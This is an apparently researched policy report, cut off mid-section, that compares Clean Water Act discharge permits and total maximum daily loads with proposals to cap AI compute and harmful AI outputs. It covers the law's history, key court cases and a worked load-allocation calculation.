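# Clean Water Act discharge permits and load caps as a model for limiting AI compute and AI outputs

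## What a discharge permit caps, and what would be capped in AI

The Clean Water Act, the main United States law on water pollution, limits what factories, sewage plants and other identifiable sources may put into rivers, lakes and coastal waters. Each source needs a permit, which normally contains numeric limits. If the water stays too dirty despite these limits, the state calculates how much of the pollutant the water can take and divides that amount among the sources. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees the system and shares the work with the states.

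Several researchers have proposed broadly similar limits for artificial intelligence (AI). Some would cap the computing power that leading developers use to build their systems, and others would cap the computing power used to run the finished systems. How far the water law's logic could support such a cap depends on what the law measures and whether AI has anything comparable to measure.

### Permits and loads on one river

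Suppose a metal-finishing factory, a town's sewage treatment plant a few kilometres downstream, and several farms in between all add phosphorus to a river. Phosphorus feeds algae, and when the algae die, their decay uses up the oxygen that fish need. The factory also releases zinc, which is poisonous to fish.

The factory and the sewage plant each discharge waste through a pipe. The Act calls such a pipe a *point source*, which it defines as "any discernible, confined and discrete conveyance" from which pollutants may enter the water. The statute's examples, reproduced in EPA's *Clean Water Act Section 502*, include pipes, ditches, wells, boats and concentrated animal feeding operations. The place where a pipe meets the river is its *outfall*.

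Rain washes fertilizer off fields and into the river all along the bank, so there is no single place to measure it. This diffuse pollution comes from *nonpoint sources* and needs no federal discharge permit. The line between point and nonpoint sources is partly legal. A farm may drain through a ditch, which the legal definition of a point source includes, but Congress excluded agricultural stormwater and water that flows back from irrigated fields. According to EPA's *Basic Information about Nonpoint Source (NPS) Pollution*, states report that nonpoint sources are the leading remaining cause of water quality problems.

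The factory and the sewage plant each need an *NPDES permit*, named after the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System. Discharging without one is illegal, even if no one can show that it harmed the river. The Act defines pollutants broadly to include heat, rock and sand as well as sewage and chemical waste. A permit lasts at most five years. The holder must sample its own discharge and send the results to the regulator in *discharge monitoring reports*. These reports are public, as EPA's *NPDES Permit Basics* explains, and a citizen who finds a violation in them can sue if regulators have not already acted.

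Federal rules attach the limits to each outfall and normally express them as mass. *Calculating NPDES permit conditions*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), gives the example of a limit of 100 kilograms of zinc per batch of waste. A factory can't meet a limit by weight by diluting its waste, because adding clean water lowers the concentration of zinc but not the amount. Temperature and acidity have no weight, so permits limit them in other units. In exceptional cases where measuring at the outfall is impractical, for instance because the pollutant is too dilute by then or the pipe ends deep under water, the permit may limit a waste stream inside the plant.

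The numbers in a permit come from two kinds of limit. A *technology-based limit* reflects what available treatment can achieve. Permit writers develop it "independently of the potential impact" of the discharge (EPA, *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual*, 2010), so two identical factories, one on a wide river and one on a creek, would start from the same limit. Permit writers derive the stricter *water-quality-based limit* from what the receiving water can bear. It applies when the technology-based limit is not enough to meet the river's *water quality standard* (EPA, *Permit Limits-TBELs and WQBELs*). That standard consists of the uses the river must support, such as swimming or a trout fishery, and the criteria that protect those uses.

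If both pipes comply with their permits and the river still has too much phosphorus, the state must work out a *total maximum daily load* (TMDL), the most phosphorus the river can receive and still meet its standard. Suppose the river can take 100 kilograms a day but now receives 160. The state could give the factory 20 kilograms and the sewage plant 30 as *wasteload allocations*, and leave 40 for farms and natural sources as a *load allocation*. It would hold back the last 10 as a *margin of safety*, because nobody can predict exactly how the river will respond. According to EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, permits generally incorporate the wasteload allocations, while the farms' share depends on a mix of state and local programmes, grants and voluntary action.

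Economists would call the damage from the phosphorus an *externality*, meaning harm that falls on outsiders rather than on the people who decide on the activity. The factory saves money by treating its waste less, and the damage falls on anglers and the next town downstream. A government can tax the activity or limit the quantity of whatever does the damage, and the Clean Water Act mainly does the second.

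### Compute and the leading developers

The AI systems in question are chiefly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Each model is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters. *Training* sets the parameters by passing huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting it after each portion. *Inference* means using the trained model, for example to answer a question. Both consist of arithmetic on specialised chips. People in the field use *compute* to mean both this computation and the hardware that performs it. They count the computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications.

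The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of a scientific review. A single answer takes far less. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a prompt and reply of 750 tokens, or word fragments, from a model with half a trillion parameters, which is roughly two operations per parameter for every token. It also cites a figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day for OpenAI. At that rate, a year of answers takes about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in the same range as training a very large model.

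Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, known as *frontier* models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the five developers that probably have the most compute in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It tentatively estimates that, measured in Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1 million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The laboratories within Google and Meta are harder to assess because both companies also use their chips to choose what people see in their feeds, and Google rents many of its chips to customers.

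The five companies together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest likely serves smaller developers, models anyone can download and run, and systems that do not process language. A cap on five named companies would not have covered that compute, though Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic's share to grow quickly.

Nor is it obvious who would hold the permit. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to its competitor xAI. A permit for the building would fall on xAI, and a permit for the computation on Anthropic. (A data centre that releases cooling water straight into a river needs a real NPDES permit, although EPA's *Water-Related Permits for Data Centers* notes that most such water goes to municipal sewers, and this is a different matter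 from a cap on the computation inside.)

### Three things an AI cap could limit

A cap could apply to the compute used to train and improve models, the compute used to run finished models, or the harmful outputs and events from deployed systems. These are easy to confuse, and a cap on one may do little to limit the others.

Many safety proposals already refer to training compute. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that they do so because total training compute roughly indicates how capable a model is. Compute is a *surrogate*, a quantity that regulators use in place of the thing they care about because it is easier to measure. The Forum would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities and treats compute as a stopgap until better measures mature.

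This surrogate also needs a rule for which operations count. The Forum would leave out those a developer uses on versions it later discards, which would exclude a great deal, judging by published spending estimates. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. These are shares of money rather than of FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so final runs may account for a larger share of the operations. Still, a cap on the final run alone would miss much of the work that makes models better. A wider category,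 *capabilities R&D compute*, covers all the computation a developer uses to make its AI more capable, including experiments and internal use of models.

That last item blurs the line between training and inference. A developer can use the same model on the same chips to answer customers in the morning and to write code for its own researchers at night. Both uses are inference, but only serving customers is deployment. The AI Futures Project favours *pacing*, which means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability is developed. Its *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a developer could also have an outside company generate training data with the developer's model and send the data back, which would make research look like serving a customer. An auditor would need to know what each block of computation was for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists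 the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future.

The closest counterpart to zinc in the river is harmful outputs and events, such as working malware that a model writes for a criminal, or a break-in by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision). These have no common unit, so nobody can add a fraudulent email to a break-in the way the state can add the factory's phosphorus to the sewage plant's. The same code may be used for a legitimate security test or for an attack, and the damage often happens far from the developer's servers, after a user has acted. The EU's AI Act does cover monitoring after release. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "post-market monitoring system" as the activities by which providers collect and review experience from the use of their systems to find out whether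 they need to correct something. The definition sets no quantity for them to report.

The term *deployment emissions* covers both inference compute and harmful outputs or events, since both arise once a system is in use, but one can change without the other. For example, a developer could halve its inference compute by producing the same answers more efficiently, and its harmful outputs would not change.

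### Which links exist for AI

A limit on zinc can rely on four conditions. Zinc is a known substance, it is discharged at a known place, a sample shows how much is passing, and biologists know roughly what concentration harms fish. The Act does not require all four for every limit. A technology-based limit requires only that someone can measure the zinc and that a treatment exists to remove it. A water-quality-based limit or a total load also requires knowing what the zinc does to the river. The question for AI is which of the four conditions hold for each of the three things that could be capped.

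Compute is easy to measure. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, written for the World Economic Forum, Joel Christoph describes it as "metered, logged and billed" and compares counting compute to measuring carbon at a smokestack. But he also concedes that "Compute is not harm", and the AI Futures Project calls its proposed limits on compute "imperfect proxies" for risk. Whether an operation on a chip leads to someone being injured depends on the model's abilities, the developer's safeguards and the user's intentions.

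The links from AI use to harm are nearly complete for one externality, carbon emissions. Bornstein and Bedi multiply an estimate of about a third of a watt-hour per query by OpenAI's 2.5 billion queries a day and by the average carbon intensity of American electricity, which gives around 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day. No similar calculation converts FLOP into a number of frauds or cyberattacks. Harmful outputs present the opposite difficulty, because they are closely linked to harm but there is no count of them.

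The nearest published AI proposals are modeled on carbon markets rather than water permits. In a *cap-and-trade* system, the government fixes a total, issues permits that add up to it and lets companies trade them. Christoph would apply this to high-stakes training runs, and Bornstein and Bedi would apply it to inference to save energy and help smaller firms. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes, would apply it to the production of robots and compute. This report therefore has to draw its comparison with water law largely from primary sources, chiefly the statute and EPA documents for water, and the writings of developers, researchers and regulators for AI.

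The choice between carbon and water regulation as a model matters because the harm from water pollution depends on where it is discharged. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so a carbon regulator can set one total and largely ignore location. A kilogram of phosphorus may harm a creek but make no visible difference to a large river. A water-style cap for AI would have to define what receives the discharge, as the river does, and what condition it has to stay in.

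## From judging the river to limiting the pipe, 1899 to 1977

Federal officials had some power over water pollution long before the Clean Water Act of 1972, but they seldom managed to use it. The main earlier law required them to show that a river was polluted and then to show who had polluted it. The 1972 law let them start by limiting what came out of the pipe.

### The Refuse Act and the conferences

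Section 13 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, usually called the Refuse Act, forbids anyone to put "refuse matter of any kind or description whatever" into navigable waters without an Army permit. The ban covers refuse from ships, wharves and factories but not liquids that flow from streets and sewers. The Army may grant a permit if its Chief of Engineers judges that the waste will not harm anchorage and navigation. The section is still in the U.S. Code as *Deposit of refuse in navigable waters generally*.

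Read literally, the 1899 law came close to requiring permits for industrial waste nationwide. The Army Corps of Engineers read it as a law for keeping shipping channels clear, and until the 1960s the government used it only occasionally, against companies that dumped solid material. In 1921, however, a spokesman for the National Association of Manufacturers opposed a bill against acid waste by arguing that the 1899 law already prohibited such waste (Andreen, 2003, *The Evolution of Water Pollution Control in the United States*).

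Congress passed a separate Federal Water Pollution Control Act in 1948 and left primary responsibility for controlling water pollution to the states. From 1956, federal officials who wanted to act against pollution that crossed a state line first had to call a conference with state officials to identify the polluters and agree on remedies. If a polluter ignored the recommendations, the federal officials could hold a public hearing, and if that failed too, they could ask the Attorney General to sue. At least 32 weeks had to pass between the announcement of a conference and a hearing, and the polluter then had at least 26 weeks to comply.

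In March 1972 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, published *Water Pollution Abatement Program*. It reported that by February 1971 federal officials had held 51 conferences, covering more than 1,300 municipalities and 1,700 industrial plants. They had also held four hearings and gone to court once. A conference in 1963 gave 17 polluters a schedule, and none of them kept to it. By early 1971 seven had finished the work, two had gone out of business, five had not finished, and three had not even handed in preliminary plans.

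The single court case concerned St. Joseph, Missouri. It was settled more than four years after the first conference, and the city then built a sewage treatment plant. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main author of the 1972 law, told his colleagues that within two years the plant was treating only half of the city's sewage (*Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1971*, Congressional Record, 1971).

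### Which polluter spoiled the river?

To give officials something firmer to enforce, the Water Quality Act of 1965 required each state to adopt water quality standards for its interstate waters and a plan for meeting them. If a polluter's waste pushed a river below the standard, the federal government could sue after giving 180 days' notice.

Suppose a stretch of river holds too little oxygen for fish, and a paper mill, a slaughterhouse and two towns upstream all discharge waste that uses up oxygen. A federal official could easily measure the oxygen and find it below the standard, but to win a lawsuit the official had to show that a particular defendant's waste had caused the shortfall. Each polluter could blame the others. GAO noted that even with testing, officials might struggle to connect a change in the water to a particular discharge. Andreen calls the need to show which polluter was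 responsible perhaps the most fundamental weakness of the approach.

Officials also lacked the information that might have settled the question. They had almost no data on the location, size or contents of industrial discharges. The Congressional Record cites an earlier audit of state permit files on 80 plants along 170 miles of the Mississippi, which found that the files gave the amount of waste for only 52 of the plants. Polluters could leave anything they considered a trade secret out of their reports, and federal officials had no right to enter a plant and check.

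Other parts of the 1965 law made suing harder still. The government had to prove a danger to health or welfare, and if the pollution affected only people in the state where it began, the governor had to consent. The court had to consider whether compliance was practicable and affordable. Many states also disagreed with federal officials over the standards, and by November 1971 only 27 of 54 states and other jurisdictions had standards that were fully approved.

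Officials tested the burden of proof so rarely that it is hard to judge how much of the failure it caused. They held no hearings after 1961, and when polluters missed their deadlines, officials often reconvened the conference and set later ones. Andreen adds that many federal officials believed in negotiation and hesitated to act where a state objected. A more determined agency might have won some cases under the old law, but it would still have had to investigate a whole river for each one.

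The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar account of the failure in *Environmental Protection Agency v. California ex rel. State Water Resources Control Board* (1976), or *EPA v. California*. The Court blamed awkwardly shared responsibilities, cumbersome enforcement, and standards that focused on "the tolerable effects rather than the preventable causes of water pollution".

### Six permits

People frustrated with these procedures turned back to the 1899 Refuse Act. The Supreme Court had ruled twice in the 1960s that the Act covered industrial pollution in general, and had also held that courts could order a polluter to stop. A prosecutor using the Act had to prove only that a factory had discharged waste without a permit, and did not need to test the river or show a danger to anyone. Federal prosecutors brought 66 such cases between October 1969 and April 1970, by Andreen's count. In March 1970,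 federal water officials also used the Act, instead of their own statute, to try to stop ten plants from discharging mercury.

However, the government had never set up a system for issuing the permits that factories were now in trouble for lacking. President Nixon ordered one in December 1970. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Administration Announces Refuse Act Permit Program* (1971) explained that Supreme Court decisions obliged the Corps to consider water quality when granting permits. The Corps would therefore issue the permits, EPA would review the applications, and the states would certify that the discharges met their standards.

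By the end of October 1971 the Corps had received 19,000 applications and issued six permits. Some estimates suggested that applications could eventually reach 300,000 and take as long as four years to process. In December a federal court held that the programme's rules conflicted with the Refuse Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kalur v. Resor, Water Quality and NEPA's Application to EPA* (1972) reported. The court barred the Corps from issuing permits for non-navigable streams, which it had planned to do.

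In *EPA v. California*, the Supreme Court pointed out a further weakness in the scheme. A prosecutor could now act on the discharge alone, but permit limits still came from water quality standards, so whoever wrote the permit had to work out how much pollution the river could absorb. The scheme also covered only industry, although towns discharged enormous amounts of sewage. It did produce the first detailed information on what American factories were putting into the water.

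### The 1972 law

The Senate Committee on Public Works studied the federal programme for two years, heard 171 witnesses, and concluded in its 1971 report that the programme was "inadequate in every vital aspect". The committee proposed to control pollution mainly through limits on the discharge itself, called *effluent limitations*. Muskie told the Senate that the head of EPA would no longer have to search for "a precise link between pollution and water quality".

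Nixon vetoed the final bill in October 1972, mainly because of its cost to the federal treasury, and Congress promptly overrode him, according to Resources' *New Legislation for Water Quality*. The opening section of the law, the U.S. Congress's *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972* (1972), sets a national goal of ending all discharges of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. It also sets an interim goal of making water clean enough for fish, wildlife and recreation by 1983, wherever attainable. Nobody could enforce these goals against a factory, but they explain why the permit system has "elimination" in its name.

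The enforceable part of the Act starts with section 301, which makes every discharge of a pollutant unlawful unless it complies with the Act. The usual way to comply is to get an NPDES permit under section 402. Before 1972 a factory could generally discharge until the government proved harm. Afterwards it could discharge only what its permit allowed. The permits covered discharges from towns as well as industry, and into small streams as well as navigable rivers.

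All this depends on the definition of a point source, which is based on how a pollutant reaches the water, not how much damage it does. Congress added the farm exemptions later, for irrigation water in 1977 and for stormwater in 1987. A ditch that carries fertilizer off a field after rain therefore needs no permit, but an identical ditch carrying waste from a fertilizer factory does.

### How EPA arrives at a number

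To set a technology-based limit, EPA has to find out how clean a well-run factory of a given type can make its waste. In a 1977 opinion that Muskie entered in the Congressional Record (*Water Pollution Control*, 1977), the Supreme Court described how EPA did this for the inorganic chemicals industry.

EPA hired a contractor to study the industry. The contractor divided it into categories, measured the pollution from existing plants and investigated the plants with the best controls. It used these measurements and economic studies to work out how much pollution each level of technology could prevent. EPA then proposed regulations, took public comments and issued final rules with exact numerical limits for 22 subcategories.

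The 1972 law set three levels of stringency for industry:

- *Best practicable control technology currently available* applied to existing plants from July 1977. A government lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that these limits should roughly match the average of the best performers in a subcategory.
- *Best available technology economically achievable* was to apply to existing plants from July 1983, a date that Congress later postponed. The same lawyer said that EPA should base these limits on the single best performer, and eliminate the discharge altogether if possible.
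- *New source performance standards* apply to newly built plants. They reflect the best control technology that anyone has demonstrated, and they may require zero discharge where that is practicable.

Cost played a limited role in the 1977 limits. EPA had to compare the total cost of treatment with the benefit of the reduction, but Muskie explained that the comparison would rule out a technology only where the cost of the last bit of cleaning was "wholly out of proportion" to what it achieved. EPA made the comparison for a whole class of plants and did not have to consider an individual plant's location, the effect of its waste on the local water or whether its owner could afford the equipment.

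For example, the inorganic chemicals rules in part 415 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations include limits for plants that make chlorine by running an electric current through brine in cells that contain mercury. Some of the mercury escapes into the waste water. The plant can add sulfide, which combines with dissolved mercury to form solid particles, and then filter the particles out. The rule limits the mercury that remains, in kilograms per 1,000 kilograms of chlorine. The table converts these limits to grams per tonne and applies them to a plant that makes 200 tonnes a day.

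| Level | Average, grams per tonne | Daily maximum, grams per tonne | Average for this plant, grams a day | Daily maximum for this plant, grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practicable technology | 0.14 | 0.28 | 28 | 56 |
| Best available technology | 0.10 | 0.23 | 20 | 46 |

The permit writer multiplies the limit per tonne by the plant's daily production. For a plant making 200 tonnes a day, the stricter level allows an average of 20 grams of mercury a day (0.10 grams times 200) and a maximum of 46 grams on any one day (0.23 grams times 200). The average covers 30 consecutive days, and the permit normally states it as a monthly average. Under federal rules, the permit writer must use a reasonable measure of actual production, because a limit based on full capacity would allow extra mercury for chlorine the plant never makes.

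The plant needs both a daily and a monthly limit because treatment works better on some days than on others. A plant that released 40 grams every day would never exceed the daily maximum, but its monthly average would be twice what the permit allows. The plant can use any method that meets the limits and doesn't have to use sulfide.

The calculation does not limit the total mercury in the river. If the plant doubled its production, its next permit could allow 40 grams a day on average, and a second plant across the river would get its own allowance. This kind of limit controls the base level of pollution "per unit of production" described in the Senate report. Congress kept water quality standards, including the total loads in section 303(d), for waters that remained too dirty even when every plant complied.

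### *du Pont v. Train*

Eight chemical companies challenged EPA's right to set limits for a whole industry. They argued that section 301 described the limits that permit writers would set for one plant at a time, and that EPA's industry-wide numbers could serve only as guidance. If they had won, each company could have negotiated its permits based on the circumstances of its own plants.

Lower courts had disagreed with one another. One appeals court agreed that EPA could only advise permit writers about existing plants. Another held that the limits applied to a plant unless the plant showed that they should not. A third told EPA to issue ranges instead of single numbers.

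In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Train* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court settled the dispute in EPA's favour by eight votes to none. For the 1983 limits, the Court relied on the statute's wording, which required limits for "categories and classes of point sources". It found no sign that Congress wanted a different method for the 1977 limits. The Court also reasoned that more than 42,000 dischargers had applied for permits, and EPA could not have studied each one in time for the companies to install equipment by the 1977 deadline.

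The Court approved the 1977 limits for existing plants on condition that EPA make some allowance for differences between plants, which its rules did by letting a plant apply for a variance. The U.S. Department of Justice (1984) later argued that EPA could also grant variances from the stricter limits to plants with "fundamentally different factors". New plants could not get variances because the Court read their standards as absolute prohibitions.

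EPA still had to set the numeric limits, and it had missed the deadlines Congress gave it. Some plants had no final guidelines, or had guidelines that did not fit them, which an early GAO review listed among the permit programme's major problems. Permit writers had to judge for themselves what technology could achieve at those plants, which brought back some of the case-by-case work that the national limits were supposed to avoid.

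### What makes a permit enforceable

The Environmental Law Reporter's *ELI Concludes Water Act Enforcement Study* (2011) quotes Congress's decision that "the threat of sanction must be real". The permit makes such a threat possible by turning general rules into a list of duties for one discharger. It also protects the discharger because, with few exceptions, a company that complies with its permit counts as complying with the parts of the Act on which the permit is based.

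Most of the evidence comes from the company's own discharge monitoring reports, and courts generally accept a reported discharge above the limit as proof of a violation. Knowingly falsifying a report is a crime. Inspectors may enter the plant, and since 1972 companies have not been able to withhold discharge data as trade secrets.

Civil liability is *strict*, meaning the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness. If the chlorine plant releases 50 grams of mercury on a day when its limit is 46, it has violated its permit even if the staff did their best. Federal rules allow a narrow defence, called an *upset*, if the operator can prove that it exceeded a technology-based limit temporarily and unintentionally, and could not reasonably have prevented it.

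The 1972 law allowed civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day. An increase in 1987 and adjustments for inflation raised the maximum to more than $68,000 a day for each violation by 2025. Some courts count a breach of a monthly average as a violation on every day of the month, so a single breach can expose a company to a penalty of about $2 million. Judges may set much lower amounts. Negligent and knowing violations can also lead to criminal fines or prison.

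Section 505 lets citizens sue only if the pollution affects their interests. They must give the company, the state and EPA 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. Any penalty goes to the US Treasury, but the court can order the company to pay the citizens' legal costs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that citizens cannot sue over violations that are wholly in the past.

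Permits must be renewed at least every five years, which gives regulators a chance to add stricter limits as technology improves. Regulators can end or change a permit sooner if the holder breaks its terms or obtained it by misrepresentation. Since 1987 a rule against *backsliding* has generally prevented a new permit from containing weaker limits than the old one. There are exceptions, for example if the company has substantially altered the plant or if new information would have justified a weaker limit in the original permit.

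States can take over the permit programme if their laws give them enough authority to run it. A state must be able to inspect plants and punish violations, and it must tell the public about each application and offer an opportunity for a hearing. EPA can object to individual permits and withdraw its approval of a state's programme. EPA approved California's programme first, in May 1973, and nearly all states now issue permits themselves.

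In *EPA v. California* (1976), California and Washington wanted federal installations within their borders to get state permits. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1972 law did not clearly require this, so EPA kept the authority to issue those permits. Congress changed the law the following year.

### No need to prove harm

In the example of the river with too little oxygen, an official under the 1972 law would compare each discharger's reports with its permit, without having to work out whether the paper mill, the slaughterhouse or the towns had killed the fish. If the mill had exceeded its limit, it would be liable even if its waste had made no difference to the fish. The Supreme Court saw this as the practical advantage of discharge limits, since regulators no longer had "to work backward from an overpolluted body of water".

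The same rule can protect a polluter, because all four dischargers can comply with their permits even if the fish still die. A factory on a large, clean river may also have to pay for treatment that makes little difference to the water. Congress accepted these drawbacks because the earlier approach had produced only one court case in more than two decades.

A regulator of AI would have similar reasons to avoid having to prove cause, since connecting a fraud or a break-in to one developer's computation could be at least as hard as connecting dead fish to one of four pipes. But EPA could leave harm out of its calculations only because it could visit working factories, measure what came out of their pipes and require the rest of the industry to match those results.

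## Capping the total load on a water body, 1972 to 2015

Section 303(d) of the Clean Water Act covers waters that stay too dirty even when every plant complies with its technology-based limits. For these waters, regulators must again work out how much pollution each one can take, a task the rest of the 1972 law let them avoid.

*Water quality standards and implementation plans*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires each state to list the waters for which technology-based limits are "not stringent enough" to meet water quality standards. The state ranks these waters by how severe the pollution is and how people use them, then sets a total maximum daily load (TMDL) for each pollutant responsible. The load must account for seasonal differences and include a margin of safety for "any lack of knowledge" about how discharges affect the water. EPA has 30 days to approve or reject the list and the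 loads. If it rejects them, it has another 30 days to produce its own.

### Twenty years of delay

EPA had until October 1973 to name the pollutants suitable for this calculation. In December 1978, apparently under a court order, it declared all pollutants suitable. The states had until June 1979 to submit their first loads, but little happened. Most states could not afford the analysis and had few measurements to use, and EPA was reluctant to step in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*. Senator Muskie had also told EPA to give section 303 "secondary priority" if it was short of staff and money, as Judge Marsha Berzon noted in a 2002 case about a California river.

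In the summer of 1980, pollution in Lake Michigan forced Chicago to close its beaches. William Scott blamed sewage from the area around Hammond, Indiana, and sued EPA for failing to set a maximum pollution load for the lake. Neither Illinois nor Indiana had submitted one. EPA argued that it had no duty to act until they did, which would have let any state block the programme by doing nothing.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected this argument in *Scott v. City of Hammond* (1984). It held that if a state failed to submit loads for long enough, its silence could amount to a "constructive submission" of no loads, meaning a formal decision that the lake needed none. EPA would then have to approve or reject that decision, and set the loads itself if it rejected it. The judges sent the case back to the lower court to find out whether the two states had decided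 not to act.

A state could defeat such a lawsuit fairly easily by submitting some loads. Another appeals court ruled that even late and legally inadequate loads were enough, according to FindLaw's *Hayes v. Whitman* (2001). In *San Francisco Baykeeper, et al V. Carol Browner*, environmental groups wanted EPA to set loads for more than 400 Californian waters. The government replied that California had submitted over 20 loads, was working on another 200 and planned to finish nearly all of them by 2011.

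Environmental groups sued in more than three dozen states, and nearly two dozen of the suits led to court orders. Some were *consent decrees*, court-enforceable settlements, in which EPA promised to set loads by fixed dates if the state did not. Wenig observed in a 1998 law review article, *How “Total” Are “Total Maximum Daily Loads”?*, that EPA had largely ignored the programme until the lawsuits and now called it the "backbone" of its approach to watersheds (the land that drains into a river or lake).

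In 1992, EPA issued rules requiring states to update their lists every two years. In 1997, it advised them to set each load within 8 to 13 years of listing the water. By January 2014, states and EPA had set more than 51,000 loads since 1996, but the latest state lists contained over 41,000 waters that still needed one. A single river may need several loads because the state normally calculates a separate one for each pollutant.

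### What goes into the total

EPA expresses the calculation as an equation:

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

Σ means "the sum of", WLA is the wasteload allocations of the point sources, LA is the load allocations of nonpoint and natural sources, and MOS is the margin of safety. Their total must not exceed the river's *loading capacity*, the amount of pollution it can take.

The figure for the farms' share is often much rougher than the figure for a sewage plant's. EPA's *Guidance for Water Quality-Based Decisions* (1991) explains that federal rules allow load allocations to range from "reasonably accurate estimates to gross allotments", depending on the data. The equation adds the measured and estimated pounds as if they were equally reliable.

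The state also has to decide which day's conditions to use in the calculation. A plant that discharges steadily does most harm in a drought, when the river has the least water to dilute the waste. States therefore usually choose a *design low flow*, often the lowest seven-day average flow expected once in ten years. Runoff from fields may do most harm after a storm or during the spring thaw. The state may set different loads for different months or levels of flow. EPA's *Loading capacity*, a set of training slides, gives the example of 5 pounds a day in May, 4 in June and 3 in July.

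### A worked example

Suppose a river carries 6.46 million gallons (about 24.5 million litres) a day at its design low flow. The upstream water contains 0.2 milligrams of a pollutant per litre (mg/L). A sewage plant adds 2 million gallons a day, bringing the flow below the outfall to 8.46 million gallons a day. The water quality standard allows no more than 1.0 mg/L.

To convert this concentration into a weight, the state multiplies it by the flow and by 8.34. A gallon of water weighs 8.34 pounds, so a million gallons at 1 mg/L, or about one part per million, contain 8.34 pounds of pollutant. The state holds back 10% as a margin of safety and estimates that farms add 12 pounds a day. The last column of the table shows the result if the farms add twice as much.

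| Step | Calculation | Pounds a day | If the farm load doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading capacity | 8.46 × 1.0 × 8.34 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Margin of safety | 10% of capacity | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Load from upstream | 6.46 × 0.2 × 8.34 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Load from farms | estimate | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Left for the plant | capacity minus the other loads and the margin | 40.7 | 28.7 |
| Plant's limit as a concentration | pounds ÷ (2 × 8.34) | 2.44 mg/L | 1.72 mg/L |

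The plant may discharge waste more than twice as concentrated as the standard allows in the river, because cleaner water from upstream dilutes it. If the river ran dry above the outfall, nothing would dilute the waste, and the discharge itself would have to meet the 1.0 mg/L standard.

When the farm load doubles, the plant's allocation falls by 12 pounds a day, or 29%, although nothing about the plant has changed. If the farms added 52.7 pounds a day, the plant's allocation would be zero.

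The example assumes that the plant's waste mixes with the whole river at once, and that none of the pollutant breaks down or settles on the riverbed. It also assumes that the farms add pollutant but no water, and that they add the same amount in a drought as in a wet week. The last assumption is especially doubtful, because rain washes most of the fertilizer off the fields and also raises the river. EPA's *Technical Guidance Manual for Developing Total Maximum Daily Loads* (1995) warns that simple low-flow models may be of limited use where the state has to control pollution in both dry and wet weather.

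Some pollutants also cause damage far downstream. Sewage uses up oxygen gradually as bacteria break it down, so the water with the least oxygen may be kilometres below the outfall. A state then needs a computer model of the river, which it checks against measurements. EPA has no list of approved models, but in its slides it advises states to keep the model simple and explain why they chose it.

### How much to hold back

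The 7.1 pounds in the example are an *explicit* margin of safety, an amount the state subtracts and allocates to no one. A state can also build an *implicit* margin into its assumptions, for instance by assuming that farmers spread more manure than they probably do. Calculating for a drought has a similar effect, since the river carries more water on most days.

The margin has no agreed size. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Margin of safety* (2017) reports that the agency has traditionally used 10%, a figure that appeared in federal examples. The agency acknowledges that 10% is difficult to justify scientifically without a statistical analysis. Margins in EPA's slides range from 5% to more than 40%. In the worked example, a 5% margin would leave the plant 44.3 pounds a day and a 40% margin 19.6, so the choice of margin can affect the plant's allocation more than a doubling of the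 farm load.

A state can run its model many times with slightly different assumptions and count how often the river meets its standard. This shows how large the margin of safety must be for, say, a 90% chance of meeting the standard. But someone still has to decide whether 90% is enough, which the Minnesota agency calls a policy decision.

The Minnesota agency also points out that when less certain calculations get larger margins, the rivers that officials know least about end up with the strictest limits, which may be too strict to be practical. Yet waiting for better data might take decades. For such cases, EPA's 1991 guidance recommends a *phased approach*, in which the state sets a load with the information it has, requires some reductions straight away, keeps monitoring the river and revises the load if the river still doesn't meet the standard.

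A state that wants to leave room for new factories or a growing town has to set aside a separate *reserve capacity*, because it can't use the margin of safety for them. In the worked example, a reserve of 5 pounds a day would reduce the existing plant's share to 35.7 pounds. Without a reserve, a newcomer could get an allocation only if someone else gave up part of theirs.

### Who gets which share

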